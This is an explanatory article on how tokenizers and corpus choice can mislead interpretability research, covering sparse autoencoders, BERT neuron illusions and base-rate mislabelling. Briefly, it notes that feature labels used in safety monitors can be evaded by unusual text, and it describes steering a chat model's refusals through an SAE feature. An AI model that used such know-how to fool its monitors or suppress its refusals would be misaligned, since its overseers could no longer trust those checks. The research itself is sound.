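# Tokenization and dataset choice as confounds in interpretability research

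## From text to a labelled feature: the steps and where they can mislead

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. In much of this work on language models, the networks behind chatbots, a researcher takes a small part of the network, finds the text that activates it, and describes what the text has in common. If the part responds to many sentences about bridges, the researcher concludes that it represents bridges.

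The conclusion that a feature represents bridges can be wrong because of how the text was split or which text was chosen. Language models receive text as tokens, which are units from a fixed vocabulary, rather than as letters or words. The program that splits the text, called the tokenizer, does so based on frequency, not meaning. Researchers also have to choose a body of text, or corpus, to search for examples, and often another to train their tools. Both tokens and corpora can be confounds, meaning that they vary together with the concept under study and can produce the same result without it.

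### How text becomes tokens

Most language models today use byte-pair encoding, according to *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025). *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (2015) adapted the method from data compression. The algorithm starts with single characters (single bytes, in most current models), counts every adjacent pair in a large corpus, merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches a preset size.

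*Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer* (Karpathy and Turgutlu, 2025) works through the string "aaabdaaabac". The pair "aa" becomes Z, which gives "ZabdZabac". Then "ab" becomes Y, which gives "ZYdZYac", and "ZY" becomes X, which leaves "XdXac". The three merges shorten the string from eleven symbols to five and expand the vocabulary from four to seven. The tokenizer splits new text by applying the same merges in the same order.

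The tokenizer of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, first cuts the text into runs of letters, digits or punctuation, each together with the space before it, and no merge may cross from one run into the next. This rule keeps the vocabulary from filling up with entries such as "dog.", "dog!" and "dog?". It also means that a space belongs to the word that follows.

Here is how GPT-2's tokenizer cuts the sentence "Farther text is at 4500", with "␣" for a space:

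`F | art | her | ␣text | ␣is | ␣at | ␣4 | 500`

Three of the words are single tokens, each including its leading space. "Farther" splits into three tokens, none related to distance, but the lowercase " farther" in the middle of a sentence is a single token, as the blogger nostalgebraist points out in *bpe blues*. Numbers also split irregularly. A follow-up post, *bpe blues +*, shows that 4500 splits after its first digit and 3500 after its second, while 2500 is a single token.

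Other tokenizers split the same text in different places. *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) describes how GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 split numbers into groups of three digits from the left, so 4500 becomes 450 and 0. Alibaba's Qwen models and early versions of Meta's Llama give each digit its own token, while newer Llama versions have a token for every number of one to three digits, according to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026). A pattern that a researcher finds over number tokens in one model may therefore have no counterpart in another.

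### Activations, neurons and the residual stream

The model looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each token. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, this vector is the first value in a running total at the token's position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this total the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds its output to it. Attention layers bring in information from earlier positions, and multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers process each position separately.

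So the stream at the word "bridge" can carry information about everything before it. It also still contains the vector of the token "bridge", unless some layer has removed it. Any tool that reads the stream can therefore easily pick up the identity of the current token.

An activation is the number, or vector of numbers, that a part of the model produces at a given token. The smallest such parts are the neurons of the MLP layers, which produce one number each. Few neurons stand for only one thing. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages browsers send to websites) and Korean text.

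The leading explanation is superposition. A network can represent more properties of its input than it has dimensions if it gives each property a direction almost at right angles to the others. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this with a tiny network that had to represent five properties in two dimensions. When the properties occurred often, the network represented only the two most important. When they were rare, it represented more than two, with some interference between them, which does little harm if the properties seldom occur together. Several directions then have a component along the same neuron, so that neuron responds to several properties.

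Neurons can also mix meanings without superposition. Bricken and colleagues imagine a model with a single on-off neuron and four equally likely situations, each followed by its own next token. If the neuron fires in only one situation, the model splits its prediction among three tokens the rest of the time, and its average prediction error (cross-entropy) is ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If the neuron fires in two situations, the model always splits its prediction between two tokens, and the error falls to ln 2, about 0.7, so training favours the neuron that mixes meanings.

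### The sparse autoencoder

If concepts lie along directions rather than in single neurons, researchers need a way to find those directions. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that learns to rebuild the model's activations from a few active units out of many. Each unit is a feature. The formulas below follow *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), which applied the method to Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet.

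The encoder turns an activation vector into feature activations:

$$a_i = \max(0,\ \mathbf{e}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + c_i)$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the model's activation vector at one token, with $D$ entries. The index $i$ runs over the $F$ features, and $F$ is larger than $D$. The vector $\mathbf{e}_i$ holds the encoder weights for feature $i$, and the constant $c_i$ is its bias. The maximum, called ReLU, replaces negative results with zero. The result, $a_i$, is how strongly feature $i$ fires.

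The decoder adds the active features back together:

$$\mathbf{r} = \mathbf{m} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} a_i\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

$\mathbf{r}$ is the reconstruction, $\mathbf{m}$ is a constant vector, and $\mathbf{d}_i$ holds the decoder weights that give feature $i$ its direction in activation space.

Training minimises the loss:

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\mathbf{x}}\Big(\|\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{r}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{F} a_i\,\|\mathbf{d}_i\|\Big)$$

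$N$ is the number of recorded activation vectors, the outer sum runs over all of them, and $\|\cdot\|$ is the length of a vector. The first term in the brackets is the squared reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty on activity, weighted by the constant $\lambda$. The penalty includes the length of each direction because training could otherwise shrink $a_i$, stretch the direction to match, and lower the loss with no gain in sparsity. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) lists several newer variants that enforce sparsity by other means, including TopK, which keeps only the largest activations, and JumpReLU, which learns a firing threshold for each feature.

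Training keeps a direction if it helps reconstruct the recorded activations with few active features. The loss has no term for whether the direction is meaningful, and the activations come from whatever text the researchers chose.

### The procedure, step by step

The work on Claude 3 Sonnet is a good example of how researchers get from raw text to a claim about a feature.

1. Choose the text. The SAE needs a training corpus, and the later search for examples needs a corpus too. Templeton and colleagues used the same one for both.
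2. Record activations. They ran the text through the model and took the residual stream halfway up, where they expected to find abstract features.
3. Train the SAE. They trained three, with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average fewer than 300 features were active at a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. In the largest SAE, about 65% of the features never fired in a sample of ten million tokens.
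4. Collect activating examples, meaning the passages on which a feature fires. The published examples for each feature came from the 20 texts that activated it most strongly.
5. Write a label, a short description such as "the Golden Gate Bridge". A person can do this, or an automated labeler, which is a language model that reads the examples.
6. Score the label. A second model, Claude 3 Opus, rated about 1,000 activations per feature for how well the text fitted the description. This measures specificity: when the feature fires, is the concept there? The reverse, sensitivity, asks whether the feature fires whenever the concept is there, and Templeton and colleagues had more trouble measuring it.
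7. Test the feature by intervention. Researchers change its activation and watch the model's output. Setting it to zero is called ablation.

### Where the procedure goes wrong

A feature's label implies that the feature belongs to the model, that it follows a concept and not the tokens, and that the words describe the concept correctly. Any one of these can be false while the others are true. Bricken and colleagues showed this by closely studying one feature in a single-layer transformer. The feature responds to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature fired.

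The Arabic feature might have existed only because of the data or the SAE's training. An SAE is trained on the model's activations, not its output, so, as Bricken and colleagues acknowledge, it could pick up structure in the text that the model doesn't use. They therefore ablated the feature, and the model's predictions of Arabic text got worse. They also trained a second transformer from different random starting weights and found a feature in it whose activations correlated with the original's at 0.91.

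Many features do not reappear when an SAE is retrained with a different random seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the seed and found that, for an SAE with 131,000 features trained on part of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. A feature that fails to reappear may still be real, since two SAEs may divide up the same activations in different but equally workable ways. But finding a feature in one run is weak evidence that the model itself contains it. Good performance figures do not settle the matter either. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that more training data affects measures of how well an SAE functions differently from the reproducibility of its individual features.

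As a further check, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends running the same method on a network with the same architecture but random weights. If the results are equally convincing there, the results from the trained model are not evidence of anything it learned. In probing, where researchers train a small classifier to predict a property from the activations, this comparison eliminated some false discoveries and substantially reduced effect sizes.

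The Arabic feature passed the ablation and second-seed tests, but it partly follows the tokenizer. Many Arabic characters take two tokens each. The letter ث, for example, becomes the byte D8 followed by the byte AB. For these characters, the feature typically fires only on the last token, and a different feature fires on the first. This split doesn't correspond to anything in written Arabic. A second seed cannot reveal the problem, because both transformers receive the same tokens. Ablation cannot reveal it either, because a feature that tracks tokens may still affect the model's predictions.

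Singh and Strouse found that GPT-3.5's accuracy at adding seven- to nine-digit numbers rose from 75.6% to 97.8% when commas forced the three-digit groups to start from the right. A feature that registers token boundaries may well be part of how a model does arithmetic, but it is a mistake to label that feature as a concept.

To catch that mistake, the researcher has to change either the tokens or the meaning while holding the other fixed. For example, a feature for distance should fire on "farther" both as a single token and as three fragments. The researcher can also force a different split of the same string. Zheng and colleagues did this at random and found that Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct kept 93.4% of its performance on average over 20 benchmarks, while OLMo-2-7B-Instruct kept 73.1%. Much of these models' computation must therefore still work after a new split, so a feature that stops firing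 under one is a poor candidate for a concept. The inference is weaker for models without instruction tuning (training to follow requests). These models produced garbled text when their input was split into single characters, so a feature may stop firing only because the input was strange.

A feature can also be real and conceptual and still carry the wrong label. The strongest activations of the Golden Gate Bridge feature are nearly all references to the bridge, but weaker ones include other tourist attractions, similar bridges and monuments. Similarly, 98% of the tokens on which the Arabic feature fired strongly were Arabic, compared with 25% of those on which it barely fired. The label "Arabic" is also too broad, since in a random sample the feature missed five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic "the", and another feature fired on them instead. Someone who looked only at the strongest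 examples would miss all of this. The choice of corpus can mislead in the same way. In the language model BERT, a single neuron has seemed to mean one thing in one corpus and something else in another.

A feature's label has to predict how the feature behaves on new text, including text that activates it weakly and passages that fit the label but weren't among the examples. A new seed or a new split won't correct a wrong label, because the label doesn't affect the feature's behavior. For Arabic script, Bricken and colleagues had an independent standard in the Unicode ranges that define the alphabet, and the feature correlated with it at 0.74 over 40 million tokens. Few concepts have such a standard. Bricken and colleagues give the counterexample of text about fantasy games, which no simple formula can identify, so a person or another model has to judge each passage.

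## Choosing the text in which activating examples are sought

Neuron 221 in BERT's final layer seemed to change its meaning from one corpus to another. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) searched several corpora for the sentences that activate it most strongly. On the question-and-answer site Quora, these were questions about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. In Wikipedia passages, they were reports of events and opened with a date, such as one about Everton football club's stadium talks on 16 June 2006. In novels, they usually described a character taking something out, such as a business card from a pocket or a walkie-talkie from a coat.

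A researcher who used only one of these corpora would have written a confident label and found no evidence against it in that corpus. Bolukbasi and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion.

They used 624,712 sentences: 164,246 questions from Quora, 58,645 Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset called QNLI, 203,736 entries from a random subset of English Wikipedia, and 198,085 sentences from online novels. BERT places a special token at the start of each sentence, and they used the final layer's vector at that token to represent the sentence. The vector has 768 values, one per neuron.

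### Neurons compared with random directions

To find out how often the illusion occurs, Bolukbasi and colleagues asked annotators whether the ten sentences in a set had anything in common. Some sets held the top ten sentences for a neuron, others held the top ten for a random direction (a randomly weighted mixture of all 768 neurons), and the rest held ten sentences picked at random. Two annotators judged each set, knowing which corpus it came from but not whether its sentences were top-activating or random.

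| Origin of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed | Sentences fitting the pattern (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% | 6.80 |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 6.89 |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% | 5.05 |

In BERT, the top sentences for random directions shared a theme as often as those for neurons, and about as many sentences fitted it, even though nobody trained BERT to use those particular directions. So a clear theme in a list of top examples is not evidence that the model uses the direction, because the list would probably have had a theme even if it didn't.

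The samples are small, and the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the original paper gives no confidence intervals. Calculated from the counts, the 95% intervals are roughly 61% to 91% for neurons, 66% to 91% for random directions and 5% to 31% for random sentences. The gap between top-activating and random sentences is therefore well supported. Neurons and random directions scored about the same, but the intervals are too wide to rule out a moderate advantage for neurons.

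After Bolukbasi and colleagues merged the annotators' descriptions that had the same meaning, an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron remained across the four corpora. If each neuron had one stable meaning, the average would be close to one.

### Three causes

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to the corpora, to the way BERT arranges sentences, and to the annotators.

Each corpus covers only a narrow part of English. A linear classifier could identify with high accuracy which of the four corpora a sentence came from using its vector, so the corpora occupy different regions of the 768-dimensional space. The top sentences for a direction are those furthest along it, so each corpus supplies sentences from the edge of its own region. These edges can be far apart and contain unrelated sentences. Random directions produce the same effect because each region has an edge in every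 direction.

This explains why the pattern changes between corpora, but not why there is a pattern at all. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the patterns mainly to local coherence. BERT puts similar sentences near one another, so the few sentences at an edge are often neighbours and share a topic. They tested this by comparing the distances among the top ten sentences with the distances from each of those sentences to its ten nearest neighbours in the full space. The two sets of distances overlapped more when annotators had found a pattern (a mean score of 0.026, where 1 is complete overlap) than when they had not (0.010, p = 0.0004). Both scores are low, so the result better supports local coherence as one source of the patterns than as the main source, which is what the paper concludes.

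A few unusual sentences also fill much of the lists. In the Quora corpus, a question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was among the top ten for 56 neurons, and the most outlying 1% of sentences filled 48% of all top-ten places. The illusion persisted when Bolukbasi and colleagues removed the most outlying 10%, so unusual sentences don't fully explain it.

Finally, people see patterns that aren't there. One annotator reported 23 patterns in 40 sets, while another reported 40 in 25.

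### Global, dataset-level and local concepts

Some directions in BERT do keep their meaning across corpora. To separate them from the rest, Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a model can arrange a concept:

- A **global concept** has a direction that works everywhere. From any starting point, moving along the direction leads to more and more sentences about mathematics, for example.
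- A **dataset-level concept** also has a direction, but the direction works only in the region that one corpus occupies.
- A **local concept** is a cluster with no direction. Sentences about mathematics lie close together, but no direction leads steadily towards more of them.

A label such as "this neuron represents mathematics" is a claim about a global concept. Top examples from one corpus cannot distinguish the three cases, because in any of them the top ten could all be sentences about mathematics.

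The test for a global direction uses all the sentences, not just those that activate a neuron most. For each neuron, Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted a corpus by activation, divided it into five equal groups, and checked whether a given token's frequency rose or fell steadily from the lowest group to the highest. Five different counts can fall in 5! = 120 orders, two of which rise or fall steadily, so a token would pass by chance 2/120, or 1.7%, of the time. They ran the test on the 915 tokens that appear at least 100 times in every corpus. The right-hand column below is calculated by multiplying the single-corpus rates.

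| Corpora | Neuron/token pairs with a steady trend in each | Expected if the corpora were independent |
|---|---|---|
| Novels | 27.0% | |
| QNLI | 22.7% | |
| Wikipedia | 29.6% | |
| Quora | 27.8% | |
| QNLI and Wikipedia | 10.9% | 6.7% |
| Novels, Wikipedia and Quora | 3.9% | 2.2% |
| All four | 1.9% | 0.5% |
| All four, in the same direction | 1.6% | 0.06% |

The 1.9% of pairs that show a trend in all four corpora is nearly four times the rate of about 0.5% expected if a trend in one corpus had no bearing on the others. The 1.7% chance rate is for a single corpus, so it is not the right baseline for this figure.

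The bottom row is stronger evidence. If trends were independent across corpora, they would all rise or all fall in only 0.06% of pairs. The observed figure is about 25 times higher, so BERT does have some global directions.

However, only about 6% of the trends found in a single corpus hold in all four: about 27% of pairs show a trend in a typical corpus, and 1.6% show the same trend in all four. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because a token that appears 100 times has only about 20 occurrences per group, and random variation can easily break a real trend. The tokens with the most trends are also mostly grammatical ones, such as the quotation mark (in 125 neurons), "can", "is", "are" and "was", which are very different from the topics that annotators wrote down.

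QNLI and the Wikipedia sample come from the same source, and they share 1.6 times as many trends as expected by chance. For the other five pairs of corpora, the ratio is about 1.2. A second corpus from the same source as the first is therefore an easier test of a label, and passing it supports the label less.

### How base rates produce a wrong label

A corpus can mislead researchers because of BERT's geometry, but it can also mislead them about a feature that behaves in exactly the same way everywhere.

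Suppose a feature fires equally strongly at the end of every four-digit number. One researcher searches an encyclopedia and another searches server documentation, where many four-digit numbers are ports (numbers that identify a service on a computer). The counts below are invented.

| Four-digit numbers per million tokens | Encyclopedia | Server documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Years | 9,000 | 500 |
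| Port numbers | 100 | 8,000 |
| Other | 900 | 1,500 |

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a number is a year, given that the feature fired on it:

$$P(\text{year}\mid\text{fires})=\frac{P(\text{fires}\mid\text{year})\,P(\text{year})}{\sum_k P(\text{fires}\mid k)\,P(k)}$$

Here $k$ runs over the three kinds of number, and $P(k)$ is that kind's share of the four-digit numbers in the corpus. The feature fires on all of them, so every $P(\text{fires}\mid k)$ equals 1 and the result is the share of years, which is 90% in the encyclopedia and 5% in the documentation. In a list of 20 examples, the first researcher will see about 18 years and write "dates", while the second will see about 16 ports and write "port numbers". Each label reflects which kind of number is most common in that researcher's corpus.

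The usual checks won't reveal the mistake if they use the same corpus. In the encyclopedia, the label "dates" is right for 90% of the tokens on which the feature fires, and the feature fires on every year. It fires on only 1,000 of the 991,000 tokens outside years, or 0.1%, so a test on random passages would find almost no false alarms. To find the error, the researcher has to look at four-digit numbers that aren't years, all of which activate the feature. Searching the server documentation would also reveal the error, because such numbers are common there.

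Something similar may happen in image models. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) labelled 123 neurons of a scene classifier with each of two collections of annotated photographs. Sixty neurons received very different labels. One was labelled "pool table" with one collection and "horse" with the other. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that differing base rates caused the differences, though they did not test this directly. Dogs, for instance, appear in 12.0% of the images in one collection and 0.5% in the other. They also considered whether the neurons respond to both concepts, but the other collection's concept usually scored below the labelling method's threshold.

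### How rare a concept can be and still appear

A corpus may also contain too few instances of a concept, or none. This matters most when researchers use ready-made examples. *DECODE* (2026) notes that sparse autoencoders typically have between 16,384 and 262,144 features, too many to inspect by hand. Researchers therefore often rely on Neuronpedia, a public website with labels and examples for the features of many models.

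For one SAE on Google's Gemma 2 27B, Neuronpedia lists a sample of 24,576 passages of 128 tokens each, or 3,145,728 tokens. If a concept occurs at a fraction $p$ of tokens, the probability that a sample of $N$ tokens contains it at least once is:

$$1-(1-p)^N\approx 1-e^{-Np}$$

A concept must occur about once per 1.05 million tokens ($Np \approx 3$) to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once. A concept that occurs once per 10 million tokens has a 73% chance of being absent. To have a 95% chance of appearing at least 20 times, enough to fill a typical list of examples, a concept must occur about once per 113,000 tokens.

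These figures are optimistic because they depend on tokens being independent. In real text, a rare subject tends to come up many times in one document and nowhere else. If each cluster of mentions falls within a single passage, the effective sample size is 24,576 passages, and the subject must appear in about one in 8,200 passages to have a 95% chance of being in the sample.

An example can also be in the sample but not in the list. One Gemma 2 27B feature, which Neuronpedia labels "base64 encoding" (a way of writing binary data as text), fires on 0.031% of tokens, or about 975 in a sample of this size. If three of those 975 belonged to a second, rarer meaning, and the feature fired equally strongly on all 975, a list of 20 would have about a 6% chance of including any of the three. If the feature fired more weakly on those three, the list would never include them.

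The corpus also differs between models on the site. The Gemma sample comes from a version of the Pile without copyrighted material; the Pile is a large mixture of web pages, books, code and academic writing. Neuronpedia used SlimPajama for an SAE on Llama 3.1 8B and OpenWebText for one on GPT-2 Small. The sample size also varies, and for the small model Pythia-70M, Neuronpedia used 32,768 passages. If two models appear to have different features for the same topic, the difference may come from the text.

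The choice of text can greatly change how many features have activating examples. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, ran ten million tokens of the web corpus RedPajama-v2 through a 131,000-feature SAE for Gemma 2 9B. On average, 15% of the features in a layer never fired, so a researcher using that sample could not have labelled them. When Paulo and colleagues used the Pile instead, which is closer to the SAE's training data, only 1% never fired.

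The share of silent features in RedPajama-v2 also fell with passage length, from 15% with passages of 256 tokens to 5% with passages of 1,024 tokens, the length used in training. Neuronpedia's passages are 128 tokens long, so features that depend on a long context may not activate in them.

Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked out how much data a reliable label needs. One of their bounds concerns the AUROC, the probability that a neuron is more active on a random input with the concept than on one without it. To measure it to within $\varepsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$, it is enough to have

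$$n=\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\,\rho\,(1-\rho)\,\varepsilon^2}$$

inputs, where $\rho$ is the share of inputs that contain the concept. For an error of 0.05 and 95% confidence, that comes to about 3,000 inputs if half contain the concept, but 740,000 if one in a thousand does. Yan and colleagues tested their theory on image models, but the mathematics applies equally to text. It assumes, however, that the inputs are independent draws from the distribution the label is meant to cover. More data from Quora would make a label more accurate for Quora, and the bound gives no assurance about novels.

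Some inputs are unlikely to appear in any corpus. *Fluent dreaming for language models* (2024) describes an algorithm that searches for fairly predictable text that activates a neuron as strongly as possible. For one neuron that responds to phrases introducing an example, it produced odd text such as "ie for example", and activations well above any in the corpus. A label needs to account for such text if it is for a safety monitor that people may try to evade, but not if it only describes how a feature behaves on ordinary prose.

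### Does a diverse corpus solve the problem?

One could reply to Bolukbasi and colleagues that their corpora were too narrow and that a mixed corpus such as the Pile would give the right answer. Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024) make this argument for their own study of GPT-2 and Pythia in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*. For each neuron they studied, they took the 20 Pile passages that activated it most strongly and counted how many of the Pile's component datasets the passages came from. All 50 of these groups of passages came from more than one component dataset, and 46 came from at least three. They also chose neurons whose output promotes one particular token, and expected these to behave more consistently than average.

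This is reasonable evidence for those neurons, but a mixed corpus may hide the illusion without removing it. When Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the same neuron's top ten activations in two corpora, the ranges overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the other 62%, all top ten sentences from one corpus activated the neuron more strongly than any sentence in the other. In these cases, a researcher who merged the corpora would have found a top ten entirely from one of them, seen a single consistent meaning, and missed the other. Neo and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem. A neuron might reach its maximum only in one kind of text, and the top passages would then all come from that kind.

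A mixed corpus is more useful if the researcher searches its components separately and compares the lists. Nobody would have called neuron 221 a song-title neuron if they had seen its three lists side by side. Including weaker activations also helps, since part of the illusion comes from looking only at the strongest ones.

One could also reply that the experiment is out of date. BERT is a small model from 2018, and Bolukbasi and colleagues examined one vector per sentence, almost entirely in the final layer. They checked layers 2 and 7 only informally, though they believe the illusion occurs there too. Their annotators also knew which corpus each set came from, which may have led them towards patterns typical of that corpus. The study concerns neurons and random directions, whereas researchers now mostly label SAE features.

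### Evidence from sparse autoencoders

SAE features should be less vulnerable to the choice of corpus in one respect, because they are zero on most text. A BERT neuron has some value for every sentence, so any corpus will yield ten top-activating sentences, even if none of them are relevant. If a corpus lacks the concept an SAE feature represents, the feature may not fire at all, and the researcher at least knows that the corpus has no examples from which to label it.

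No one appears to have directly repeated the four-corpus experiment on SAE features. The closest modern equivalent of its random-direction control is in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), where SAEs with partly random components scored 0.87 for interpretability and fully trained ones 0.90. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) investigated why classifiers built on SAE features did badly when the type of text changed, and traced one failure to a feature that did not generalize to the new text.

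Standard scoring would not detect such a failure. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* describes a widely used pipeline, from the benchmark suite SAEBench, that takes the passages for writing a label and the passages for scoring it from the same two-million-token sample of web text. The two sets of passages are different, so the score measures whether the label fits new examples from that sample, but not whether it fits another kind of text.

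Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested labels on text unlike the examples they were written from, changing the language but keeping the meaning. Serbian is useful for this because people write it in both the Latin and the Cyrillic alphabet, and a fixed rule converts one into the other. Karne ran 300 sentences through Gemma 3 27B in English, Russian and Serbian in both alphabets. He selected features that fired on both an English sentence and a reworded Russian version of it, and whose Neuronpedia labels described a topic. If those labels are right, the features should also fire on the Serbian versions.

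In layer 53 of the model's 62 layers, the features failed to fire on 7.3% of reworded English sentences, 15.4% of the original Russian ones, 25.6% in Serbian Latin and 34.6% in Serbian Cyrillic. For example, a feature labelled "political leaders" fired on a sentence about a leader named Hu in the other three versions but not in Serbian Cyrillic. The gap was smaller in earlier layers. In layer 16, the failure rate was 14.8% for reworded English and 21.0% for Serbian.

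These labels are too broad, a milder error than the one with neuron 221. In a manual check of some of the features that failed, most of the labels fitted their own top examples. The features tracked meaning to some extent, since they fired on most of the Serbian sentences. But the labels left out that the features work best in the languages most common in web text, and probably in the model's training data.

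Karne's comparison with English somewhat exaggerates the problem, because he chose features that fired on the English and Russian sentences. The comparison between the two Serbian alphabets avoids this bias, but changing the alphabet also changes the tokens. Karne found almost no correlation between the difference in token count and the overlap in active features, but two versions of a sentence can have the same number of tokens and share none of them. Even when a feature doesn't fire, the model may still represent the meaning through a more general feature that does.

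## Choosing the text on which a sparse autoencoder is trained

The features an SAE learns depend on its training text. A wider search for activating examples can correct a feature's label, but it can't add a feature the SAE never learned. A researcher who finds no feature for a concept may conclude that the model doesn't represent it, when the concept was just too rare in the SAE's training text.

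### Why frequent concepts get the features

The training loss is an average over all the recorded activations. Suppose a feature dedicated to one concept would lower the loss by an amount $g$ each time the concept occurs, after subtracting the penalty for firing. If the concept occurs at a fraction $p$ of tokens, the feature lowers the average loss by

$$\Delta L = p\,g$$

An SAE has a fixed number of features, so training favours the concepts with the largest $pg$, where $p$ is how often a concept occurs and $g$ is how much a feature for it reduces the loss per occurrence. To be favoured equally, a concept that occurs once per million tokens has to reduce the loss 100 times as much per occurrence as one that occurs once per 10,000 tokens. Very frequent words and stock phrases compete for the same features. Ranking concepts by $pg$ is a simplification because it treats each feature separately,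 whereas several features usually reconstruct an activation together.

Templeton and colleagues measured the effect of frequency in Claude 3 Sonnet. They took 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. To look for a concept's feature, they gave the model a prompt ending in the concept's name, took the five features that fired most strongly on the last token, and had Sonnet label each one. A person then judged whether any label specifically named the concept.

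Elements that appeared often in the training data almost always had a feature, while rarely mentioned ones did not. In all three SAEs, a concept had a 50% chance of having its own feature when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live features (those that fired at least once in the ten-million-token sample). That frequency is a little less than once per million tokens for the smallest SAE, once per 2.7 million for the middle one and once per 12 million for the largest. By the same rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need an SAE with roughly a billion live features.

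Sonnet can list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them, even in their largest SAE. The model's activations may still carry the missing information through combinations of broader features. For example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together identify New York City.

This study cannot distinguish the effect of the SAEs' training text from that of Sonnet's. The SAEs' corpus closely resembled Sonnet's pretraining data, so a concept rare in one was rare in the other. An element might lack a feature because it seldom appeared in the SAE's training text, or because the model had learned little about it. Separating these explanations requires keeping the model fixed and changing the SAE's text.

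### The refusal direction in a small chat model

An experiment on Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat studied refusal, which is a good test case because the researchers already knew which direction they wanted the SAE to find. The refusal direction is the average difference between the model's activations on harmful and harmless instructions, calculated here from 64 pairs.

The researchers trained two SAEs on the residual stream halfway through the model. Each had 32,768 features and was trained on 400 million tokens, with all other settings the same. One used text from the Pile and the other used LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million conversations with chatbots. The researchers wrapped the Pile passages in the model's chat format so that the presence of formatting tokens alone would not distinguish the two corpora.

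| SAE's training text | Variance explained on chat text | Variance explained on the Pile | Active features per token on chat text | Active features per token on the Pile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat logs | 81.2% | 74.2% | 57 | 71 |
| The Pile | 75.4% | 80.8% | 75 | 63 |

On each corpus, the SAE trained on the other kind of text explained six or seven percentage points less of the variance than the SAE trained on matching text, even though it used more features. These averages come from only 20 passages of 2,048 tokens per corpus, but the gap appears on both corpora.

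The gap was much larger for refusal. The researchers tried to rebuild the refusal direction from a few features at a time, starting with those whose average activation differed most between harmful and harmless instructions. It took more than 32 features from the Pile SAE to do better than a single feature from the chat SAE.

That one feature, from the chat SAE, fired at the end of harmful requests, on the formatting tokens just before the model's reply. The Pile SAE's two most important features had no clear connection with refusal. One often fired at the end of the assistant's replies, and the other fired on line breaks, often in text about chemistry. The Pile feature closest to the refusal direction seemed to respond to any mention of harm, including words such as "bomb". These labels rest on a quick look at the top examples, but they fit the frequency account, since general web text and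 books probably contain many descriptions of harm and few harmful requests to an assistant. The chat SAE's feature was also more effective than the Pile SAE's for steering the model's refusals.

The researchers then asked whether the training text mattered more than the model. They trained two more SAEs on the base version of Qwen, before its chat training, again using chat text for one and the Pile for the other. The SAE trained on the base model with chat text recovered the chat model's refusal direction better than the SAE trained on the chat model with the Pile. So, at least for this direction, a feature can be missing from an SAE because of the text it was trained on, which the Claude study could not establish.

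The experiment covers one small model, one type of SAE and one dictionary size. A much wider SAE might have learned a clean refusal feature from the Pile. The experiment also included only one run for each combination of model and corpus, so the effect of the text can't be separated from random variation between runs.

### Why a difference needs a second run

Changing only the random seed changes many of an SAE's features, as the comparison on Llama 3 8B showed. Paulo and Belrose also trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each, the same number as in the refusal experiment, on one MLP layer of Pythia 160M. They trained both on the same eight billion tokens of the Pile, in the same order.

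Paulo and Belrose paired the features of the two SAEs twice, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both. Only 42% of the features were shared. With nine runs, about 35% of the features in a typical run still appeared in none of the other eight.

So if a researcher compared one Pile SAE with one chat SAE of this kind and found that 58% of the features had no counterpart, that result would not be evidence that the text had any effect. A feature with a clear meaning can also lack a counterpart by chance. One unshared feature responded to abbreviated country names in United States Supreme Court citations, and its label scored 0.87 out of 1. Its closest match in the other run responded to characters inside longer words, often in languages other than English.

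A short calculation shows how much a second run helps. Suppose that the text makes no difference and that a particular feature appears in any given run with probability $q$. With $n$ runs on each corpus, the probability that the feature appears in every chat run and in no Pile run is

$$q^n(1-q)^n \le \left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^n$$

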